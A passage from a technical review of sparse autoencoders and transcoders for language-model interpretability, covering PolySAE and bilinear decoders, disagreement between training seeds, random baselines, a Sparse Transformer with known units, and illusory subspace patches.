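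In the main example, one feature in the GPT-2 autoencoder responds to "star" and "stars", another responds to "coffee" and "tea", and both are active on "Starbucks" in a text about coffee and beer. A linear decoder with only these two features can't produce anything outside the plane of their two vectors. Adding a term in the product z_star z_coffee gives the decoder a third direction, which can represent the brand.

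Koromilas and colleagues write that a linear model can't distinguish the brand from a mere co-occurrence of "star" and "coffee". The product doesn't solve this problem by itself, because it is positive whenever both features are active, whatever the reason. The PolySAE decoder gives the same output for the same activations, so it can distinguish the two cases only if the encoder gives them different codes.

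The experiments covered four models and three ways of enforcing sparsity (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes). All the autoencoders had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. To measure how well single features match known concepts, Koromilas and colleagues picked the most informative feature for each class in six text classification datasets and trained a classifier on that feature alone. The table averages over the three sparsity methods and lists the linear decoder's score before PolySAE's. The scores for five features are calculated from the gains they report.

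| Model | F1 with one feature (%) | F1 with five features (%) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 / 77.9 | 80.5 / 84.6 | 0.55 / 0.56 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 / 76.3 | 77.8 / 86.8 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 / 76.8 | 78.6 / 87.3 | 0.23 / 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 / 67.8 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 1.62 / 1.66 |

The average gain with one feature is about 8 percentage points. It is smallest for Gemma-2-2B, the largest model, where it nearly disappears with five features.

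PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher than the linear decoder's in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in three, even though PolySAE can do everything a linear decoder can. The differences are small, and the language models worked about equally well with either reconstruction. If products of features made up much of what linear decoders miss, the error should have fallen. The product terms seem instead to change which features the autoencoder learns, and the new features match the labels in these datasets better.

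Koromilas and colleagues also report that PolySAE's activations for different classes lie 2 to 10 times further apart. But this distance grows with the scale of the activations, so the comparison is hard to interpret unless both autoencoders use the same scale.

As evidence that the products capture meaning, they compare the strength of each pair's interaction with how often the two features occur together. The correlation is only 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary autoencoder's activations. This comparison is uneven, because the covariance and the co-occurrence counts both come from activations on text, whereas the interaction strengths come from the decoder's weights.

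The pairs themselves are better evidence. About 292,000 pairs had a non-negligible interaction, and GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of them on how well the interaction matched the combined concept. About 12% of the rated pairs scored above 0.9 out of 1. Examples of pairs include "genetic" with "mod" in "genetically-modified", and "surgery" with "trans" for gender reassignment surgery.

### Edits that depend on the other features

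With products in the decoder, the change from an edit depends on which other features are active. To see how, take only the linear and pair terms and write λ for λ_2. The vectors are symmetric, meaning that B_ij = B_ji. When z_i becomes z_i + t, three things happen:

- The linear term grows by t a_i.
- For every other feature j, the product z_i z_j grows by t z_j. It occurs twice in the sum, as ij and as ji, so this adds 2λt z_j B_ij.
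- The square z_i² grows by 2t z_i + t², which adds λ(2t z_i + t²) B_ii.

The total change in the output is therefore

t a_i + λ(2t Σ_j z_j B_ij + t² B_ii),

where the sum includes j = i and uses the activations before the edit. The triple term adds further parts that depend on products of two other activations.

Suppose "star" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "coffee" has the vector (0, 1, 0), and the pair term adds z_star z_coffee along the third axis. The output is (z_star, z_coffee, z_star z_coffee). Raising "star" from 0 to 1 changes the output by (1, 0, 0) if "coffee" is inactive and by (1, 0, 3) if "coffee" has activation 3, so no single vector describes the effect of the "star" feature.

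Ablation effects are no longer additive either, even before any later layer acts on them. With activations of 1 and 3, the output is (1, 3, 3). Ablating only "star" changes it by (−1, 0, −3), and ablating only "coffee" changes it by (0, −3, −3). These changes sum to (−1, −3, −6), but ablating both features together changes the output by (−1, −3, −3). Each single ablation removes the product, so the sum counts it twice.

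One can still make exact edits by adding the difference between the edited and unedited decodings to x. But computing that difference requires the whole code at every position, so one can no longer clamp a feature by adding a known multiple of one vector. One also can't make the edit permanent by changing a bias.

Reading connections from weights becomes harder in the same way. In a transcoder with such a decoder, a later feature with encoder vector w would have a virtual weight a_i · w for each earlier feature and a virtual weight B_ij · w for each pair of earlier features. One could instead treat the 64 squares s_r² as additional features with the fixed vectors c_r, since the pair term is a weighted sum of these vectors. The output would again be a sum of fixed vectors, with only 64 added. But each s_r can mix thousands of features, so a person would probably find the squares hard to interpret.

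Koromilas and colleagues avoided these complications in their steering test. For 27 combined concepts, they added a multiple of a_i + a_j to layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, leaving out the product. They wrote 12 neutral prompts for each concept and measured how highly the model ranked the target token. Steering with PolySAE's vectors improved the rank in 230 of 324 cases compared with no steering, and did better than steering with an ordinary autoencoder's vectors on 21 of the 27 concepts.

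This is a test of ordinary vector addition, so it can't show that the product terms are useful for steering. The results suggest that training with products leads to better linear vectors, but the concepts came from the paper's own lists of PolySAE interactions, which favours PolySAE. In one example, the prompt was about a controversial cross-border pipeline, and adding the vectors for "Canada" and "oil" was meant to produce "Keystone". The ordinary autoencoder's vectors produced "Trans Mountain", which is also a Canadian oil pipeline but doesn't cross the border.

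### Bilinear autoencoders

PolySAE multiplies feature activations. A bilinear autoencoder multiplies the coordinates of x instead. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, reconstruct the table of all products of two coordinates, X = x xᵀ. For x = (1, 2), this table is

[1 2; 2 4],

with the squares of the coordinates on the diagonal and their product in the other two places.

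Each feature has a symmetric matrix W_i. The encoder computes z_i = xᵀ W_i x, and the decoder returns Σ_i z_i W_i as its estimate of X. This decoder is linear because it adds fixed matrices scaled by activations. The step from x to X is nonlinear. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, X has about a million entries, but the training loss depends only on dot products, which can be computed without writing X out.

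In the simplest case, W_i = w wᵀ for some vector w, and the activation is (w·x)². This feature is strongly active far from a plane on either side, whereas an ordinary feature is active on only one side of a flat boundary. Dooms and colleagues also combine several such matrices into one "composite" feature, which can pick out an ellipsoid or a hyperboloid. If W_i is the identity on a plane and zero on directions perpendicular to it, then z_i is the squared distance from the origin within that plane, so one feature can detect a ring of weekdays that an ordinary autoencoder would cover with several.

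The activation of this ring feature is the same for every day, so it doesn't identify the day. That information is in the rest of X. For x = (cos θ, sin θ), the entries of X are

(1 + cos 2θ)/2, (1 − cos 2θ)/2 and (sin 2θ)/2.

The table therefore contains the doubled angle 2θ, which is the same for opposite points. Seven evenly spaced days still have seven different doubled angles, but with 12 evenly spaced months, January and July would have the same one.

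The cause is that (−x)(−x)ᵀ = x xᵀ, so X can't distinguish x from −x. This can be an advantage when a model represents one concept by a direction whose sign doesn't matter, because an ordinary autoencoder needs two features for it and a bilinear one needs only one. Less information is lost than the example suggests, because only the overall sign of x disappears. If x has an additional constant coordinate, as in (1, cos θ, sin θ), its products with the other two are cos θ and sin θ, which restore the angle.

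### Writing a bilinear edit back into the model

The model needs an activation vector, while a bilinear autoencoder returns a matrix. Changing z_i to c gives

X′ = X + (c − z_i) W_i,

which looks just like the edit formula for a linear decoder. But usually no vector x′ satisfies x′x′ᵀ = X′. Take x = (1, 2) and a feature that measures the square of the first coordinate. Its activation is 1, and ablating it gives

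[0 2; 2 4].

The zero requires the first coordinate of x′ to be 0, but then its product with the second coordinate can't be 2. The closest match, by squared error, is about (0.84, 2.03) or its negative. Ablating an ordinary feature with decoder vector (1, 0) and activation 1 would have given (0, 2). The matrix edit only reduces the first coordinate from 1 to about 0.84 in magnitude because the off-diagonal products, which other features describe, are still 2, and they can't be matched if that coordinate is 0.

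A better approach might be to change x directly until the feature has the intended activation. The gradient of z_i with respect to x is 2W_i x, so the direction that increases z_i fastest depends on the current x. If the feature is (w·x)², where w has length 1, and w·x is 0, then the gradient is zero. Adding either 2w or −2w raises the activation to 4, but the two changes could have opposite effects on the model. For the ring feature, the gradient points outward from the centre, so following it makes the day more pronounced without changing which day it is. Changing Monday to Tuesday requires rotating x within the plane that W_i identifies.

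In both papers, Dooms and his coauthors leave causal tests and steering to future work. They expect that knowing the exact geometry will help keep edits on the manifold, but it is too early to compare bilinear features with ordinary ones for patching or steering.

So far, the evidence concerns what the features describe. Dooms and Gauderis looked at about 50 candidate features in a small Qwen3 model, and roughly half showed some nonlinear structure beyond the usual one or few directions. In a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, composite features reconstructed X better than single squares at every layer tested, and unrestricted quadratic features did better still. Five dimensions were enough to describe most composite features well. One such feature places uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

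### The case for a larger linear dictionary

A defender of the linear decoder can reply that none of these cases requires a new decoder, only more features. A dictionary can include "star", "coffee" and "Starbucks" as three separate features. If the first two are either 0 or 1, their product equals

ReLU(z_star + z_coffee − 1),

which is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. An encoder can compute this from x if both features are linearly accessible, and the decoder then only has to add a fixed vector for the brand. The nonlinearity moves from the decoder to the encoder, where an autoencoder already has one. Koromilas and colleagues accept that a large enough linear dictionary can hold features at several levels of abstraction and that this gives good reconstruction and interventions.

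One drawback of a linear decoder is that it may need a larger dictionary. If each of the 292,000 interacting pairs in the GPT-2 PolySAE needed its own feature, the dictionary would be about 19 times as large. If only the 12% with high ratings did, it would be about three times as large. Both sizes are feasible, since Anthropic has trained far larger dictionaries. But more features also lead to more feature splitting, where one concept splits into several narrower ones.

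A larger dictionary may not bring all of PolySAE's benefits either. PolySAE kept its advantage in the classification tests across dictionaries of about 2,000 to 16,000 features, though these are too small to show whether the advantage would last with millions of features. Larger dictionaries also left the nonlinear error almost unchanged in the middle layers of Gemma 2, but PolySAE did not improve reconstruction, so there is little reason to expect that adding products of features would remove this error.

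Koromilas and colleagues are more concerned about understanding. A separate "Starbucks" feature has no visible connection to "star" or "coffee", so the dictionary doesn't reveal how the model builds the concept from its parts. They don't show that GPT-2 builds it from those parts, though. A model could just as well recognise the brand name as a unit, in which case a separate feature would describe it more accurately.

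Moving along a curve requires changing several features together. Moving from Monday to Tuesday means adding d_Tuesday − d_Monday (if both activations are 1), which is still a fixed vector that one can compute in advance. The difficulty is that an ordinary dictionary doesn't record that these two features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues can recover such groups from the features' activation patterns, but they consider this a workaround, since features that take part in several manifolds make the groups unreliable.

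## Whether decoder directions are the model's own variables

A dictionary can describe activation vectors well without containing the quantities that the model computes with. If someone steers with a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" and the model starts to produce text about bridges, this shows that adding a multiple of d_i changes the output and that the change fits the feature's label. It does not establish that the model itself uses d_i as a unit, meaning that on ordinary text some earlier component writes this vector when the concept is present and later components respond to it.

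The linear decoder makes it easy to test whether an edit has an effect, because the edited vector is always x + (c − z_i) d_i. But the formula holds for any decoder vectors, even random ones, so being able to make the edit is no evidence that the model uses the direction. The steering benchmarks test whether the effect matches the feature's label, and often it doesn't. Even when it does, the edit may act through a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore rate an intervention with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence for a feature's role in a mechanism. For stronger evidence, they ask for controls on reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways.

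### Different seeds, different features

If a model has its own set of variables and autoencoder training finds them, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Because features have no natural order, the paper pairs them across autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. It counts a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

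Two autoencoders trained with different random seeds on an MLP in Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. This overlap is far more than chance would give, since the closest of 33,000 random vectors to a given direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. But when nine autoencoders were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight.

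A feature without a match in another seed can still be interpretable. One such feature activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting which texts activate it. On average, though, features found in more seeds were easier to interpret.

Perhaps each run finds a different part of a long list of real features. If runs drew from this list at random, larger dictionaries would overlap more, because each would cover more of the list, but Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap fell as dictionaries grew. The idea could still be right if all runs find the common features first and larger dictionaries then add rare ones that differ between runs. The most frequently active features tended to be shared and the rarest did not, but many unshared features were active more often than typical shared ones.

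ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 had found that seeds shared over 90% of their features. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of autoencoder rather than from the language model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. Their results are good evidence against completeness, but they don't settle whether the shared features are variables of the model, since two runs can share the same error.

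Features can also recur across autoencoders for the trivial reason that the autoencoders were initialized with the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, using Google DeepMind's public autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that all of these autoencoders shared a seed, which probably explains some of the matches.

### Splitting and absorption

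The features also depend on dictionary size, since larger dictionaries split features more. Suppose the activation vector for some concept is always (1, 0.3) or (1, −0.3), equally often. The best single decoder vector points along (1, 0) and leaves about 8% of the squared length unexplained, while two decoder vectors leave nothing unexplained. A larger dictionary will therefore tend to split the concept into two features, even if no later layer reads the second coordinate and the model has only one variable for the concept.

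Paulo and Belrose describe how Leask and colleagues used a "meta" autoencoder to break a dictionary's features down into more specific ones. So there may be no dictionary size at which the features are the right units.

Absorption, as in the earlier example of "city" and "Paris", makes a feature's activation an unreliable sign of its concept. For example, a feature for words that start with L can stay at zero on "lion", a case Paulo and Belrose take from Chanin and colleagues. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature doesn't imply that the information is absent. The sparsity penalty causes the exception for "lion", and there is no reason to expect the same exception in the model's own variables.

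Absorption is probably not the main reason that training runs with different seeds learn different features. Absorption gets worse when fewer features are active and when training lasts longer, but Paulo and Belrose found that both changes made the features learned from different seeds more similar.

### Random networks

Researchers often defend a dictionary with an automated interpretability score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed such scores for both trained and randomized networks. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, and others had random ones. As a control, they gave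 the trained model fresh noise in place of every token embedding, so a token never had the same vector twice.

They scored 100 features from each autoencoder with the same kind of highlighted-token test that Paulo and colleagues used for skip transcoders. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, consistent with what Bricken and colleagues had found for a one-layer model.

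One explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and that a random network preserves much of this structure. A feature for a single token is then easy to learn and explain. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in random models.

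So the features of trained and random models differ, and the experiment is no reason to think autoencoders find nothing in a trained model. But a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation if an untrained network gets the same score.

### Random dictionaries

Another test keeps the trained model and randomises the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Each data point was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and the autoencoders had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the 3,200 directions (with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders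 also found almost none, while TopK found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of which were among the most common features.

This test is hard because, under the rough formula for sparse recovery used earlier, it needs about 20 × ln(3,200/20), or 101, dimensions, and the data had 100. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so the task was possible, and the explained variance did not show that the other dictionaries were wrong.

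They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, keeping part of each one at or near its random starting values. A "frozen decoder" keeps its random decoder vectors, and a "frozen encoder" keeps its random encoder vectors. A "soft-frozen decoder" can learn, but each decoder vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active features, averaged over three seeds. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best one or five features for a concept.

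| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that the random baselines match trained autoencoders, but they take the best baseline separately for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across three layers of two models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for editing.

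The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6 perpendicular to that starting point. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The learned component may explain this baseline's good editing results and its interpretability score of 0.88 against 0.90.

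The editing scores are also easy to misread, because an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The test resembles the city task of Hoang and colleagues, in which an edit should change only one fact, and the score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving the rest alone. One frozen decoder for Llama-3-8B, which explained none of the variance, scored 0.485. The frozen decoder's 0.554 in the table is therefore barely better than no edit, while the trained autoencoder's 0.720 is clearly better. In the other two settings, even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so those comparisons provide little evidence about decoder directions.

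The baselines are still a useful check, especially for probing. Among tens of thousands of random features, one will often correlate with a given concept, so a good probing score with one feature is weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned that concept's direction. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the usual measures, not a verdict on autoencoders, and they did not test transcoders.

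### A language model with known units

Artificial data leaves open whether the same failures occur with language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model whose MLP units could serve as the right answer. It has five layers and activation vectors with 256 entries, and its training text was TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active:

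MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x)).

Each MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight fixed vectors, each scaled by one activation, so this model's MLPs already have the form of a transcoder with a linear decoder. Row i of V_in contains neuron i's input weights, and column i of V_out is the vector that neuron i adds to the output, scaled by its activation.

The neurons were fairly interpretable. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell with 86.6% accuracy whether a text activates it, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 66.7% for one with equally wide MLPs. Circuits were also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability, and removing those 11 cut the probability to a fifth. For 15 of 16 prompts, 49 or fewer neurons were enough to reach 95%, with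 a median of 12.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an autoencoder on the output of the layer 2 MLP and a transcoder on its input and output. Both had 8,192 features with eight active, like the MLP. For each true output vector, they found the most similar decoder vector, and then they averaged the cosine similarities.

| Features allowed | Autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.464 | 0.709 |
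| TopK, 4 active | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.365 | 0.559 |

By chance, the best of 8,192 random vectors in 256 dimensions would typically reach a similarity of about 0.24, although this level may be higher for real activations because they favour some directions. Both methods therefore learned something about the true vectors, and the transcoder learned much more. But vectors with a similarity of 0.709 are about 45 degrees apart, so that average is not close to full recovery. The transcoder recovered the true input vectors less well, with an average similarity of 0.564.

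The autoencoder failed even though the data fit its assumptions exactly. Every output was a sum of eight vectors from a fixed set of 8,192, with positive coefficients, and the decoder had room for the whole set. By the rough formula, recovery needs only about 55 dimensions, and the outputs had 256. Korznikov and colleagues think that an autoencoder can reconstruct well with directions that are merely convenient, while a transcoder has less freedom to do so because it has to reproduce a computation.

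The encoder may explain at least as much of the transcoder's advantage. Each true neuron starts with a dot product between its input vector and x, so the transcoder can compute the correct activations by copying V_in. The autoencoder receives only the sum of the eight output vectors and must infer which eight were added, and one matrix followed by TopK is generally not enough for that. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder also did better with 4 or 16 active features and with other sparsity rules, where it no longer has the same form as the MLP. But its encoder could still apply the true input vectors directly to x in those cases. An ordinary model's MLP has no such sparse units to copy, so the transcoder's advantage may be smaller there.

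Another experiment with the same model supports the idea that ordinary MLPs pack many sparse units into fewer neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, with a normalised squared error of 7.8%. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's associations. One dense neuron combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. The dense neurons' weight vectors also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' vectors, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled weights. So a dense network can approximate a sum over a much larger set of directions, although the researchers trained this one to do that.

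### Waking a dormant pathway

An edit may have exactly the predicted effect without involving one of the model's own variables. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a tiny network that copies a number t. Its hidden vector is h = (t, 0, t) and its output is 2h_2 + h_3, so the output comes entirely from the third coordinate. The first coordinate also equals t but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero.

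We can patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 by replacing the part of h that lies along v with its value from another input. If the original input has t = 1 and the other has t = 5, the parts along v have lengths 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2) v = (2, 2, 0) and turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if t had been 5. Yet v doesn't include the third coordinate, which normally carries t to the output. The patch instead takes t from the first coordinate, which has no effect on the output, and uses it to change the second, which affects the output but is always 0 without the patch.

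Such directions also exist in language models. Makelov and colleagues used the task from Ge and colleagues' example, where GPT-2 Small has to predict that John gives something to Mary. They trained one direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer, so that patching along either one would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's scores. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scored higher on average.

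| Patch | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared without the ignored part, and patching all the neurons at once had no useful effect. Both results would be expected if the patch had activated a dormant pathway. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

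Patching is especially likely to mislead in MLP neurons because W_2 maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in neuron space have no effect on the MLP's output. In contrast, every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component. The residual stream is also the only route forward at a given token position, so the real signal can't bypass a patch there.

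### Are decoder vectors exposed to this illusion?

An autoencoder's architecture doesn't rule out the illusion. In the tiny network, a feature with encoder vector (1, 0, 0) and decoder vector (0, 0.5, 0) would have activation 1 on the first input and 5 on the second. Patching the activation from 1 to 5 would add (0, 2, 0), and the output would again be 5.

An autoencoder is unlikely to learn such a feature because it is trained to reconstruct its input, whereas Makelov and colleagues trained their directions to change the output. The second coordinate is always zero in the data, so a decoder vector that writes to it increases the reconstruction error. For positive t, the decoder vector (1, 0, 1)/√2 reconstructs every hidden vector perfectly, while v leaves at least 75% of the squared length unexplained. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, raised a similar worry about directions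 optimised for their effects by a search, and the same reply applies.

This protection is incomplete. Suppose imperfect training leaves a decoder vector with a small entry of 0.05 in a dormant coordinate, and a later neuron reads that coordinate with a bias of −0.3. At an activation of 1 the neuron stays off, but at 10 it receives 0.5 and switches on. Strong steering can thus activate a pathway that ordinary text never does. Ablation is less prone to this problem because it subtracts only the feature's usual contribution. The protection also weakens when researchers search tens of thousands of features for the ones with the largest effect on an answer, or train a mask to choose them. They are then optimising for the effect again, and may select a few illusory features.

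Autoencoders on MLP neurons have to reconstruct all the neurons' activity, including the part that W_2 discards, so some of their features may describe patterns that don't affect anything downstream.

### The evidence in favour

Several results from earlier sections are hard to explain if decoder vectors are arbitrary. They include the effects of the Arabic-script feature, the mostly correct guesses that Dunefsky and colleagues made about transcoder features without seeing their texts, the predictable wrong answers in Haiku's addition circuit, and the nine features that Gemma needed for a labelling task. The Arabic-script feature also had a close counterpart in a model trained with a different seed. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two autoencoders trained on the same model.

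Most of these results concern a few well-chosen features or a group edited together, as in the addition experiment, which suppressed whole groups of features. If a model uses a space of several dimensions, editing enough features to span that space will have the expected effect whether or not any single decoder vector is one of the model's own variables. So there is fairly good evidence that some learned directions lie in spaces the model uses, but much weaker evidence that each d_i is one of the model's own variables.

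### Telling a coordinate from a variable

One useful experiment would compare a pair of features with mixtures of them. The directions d_1 + d_2 and d_1 − d_2 span the same plane as d_1 and d_2, so a component that only multiplies by a matrix gives no reason to prefer either pair. A nonlinear step can provide one. If a later neuron's response depends on the amount of d_1 but not the amount of d_2, the original pair describes that neuron more simply than the mixtures do. Researchers could vary both activations within their normal ranges and check which pair better separates the responses of later layers. If the mixtures did just as well, d_1 would be only a useful coordinate, not one of the model's own variables.

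One could similarly compare the effects of ablating features that many seeds share with the effects of ablating unshared features that are active equally often and equally strongly. If the shared features had larger and more predictable effects, agreement between seeds would be a sign that the model uses them. If not, the seeds might agree only because those features are easy to learn from the data.

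The tests of Makelov and colleagues apply directly to any particular edit. Researchers can remove the part of d_i that does not affect the relevant later components, and compare the feature's effect with that of patching the whole activation vector. A negative result from ablation alone is less informative because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, a model with a redundant pathway may still work without a feature it normally uses.

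The Sparse Transformer could provide a more direct test. Researchers could train transcoders on the dense MLP that imitates the sparse one and check whether they recover the original 8,192 output vectors. Success would be good evidence that transcoders can find sparse units that a dense network has packed into fewer neurons. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the dense MLP might compute nearly the same outputs in a different way.
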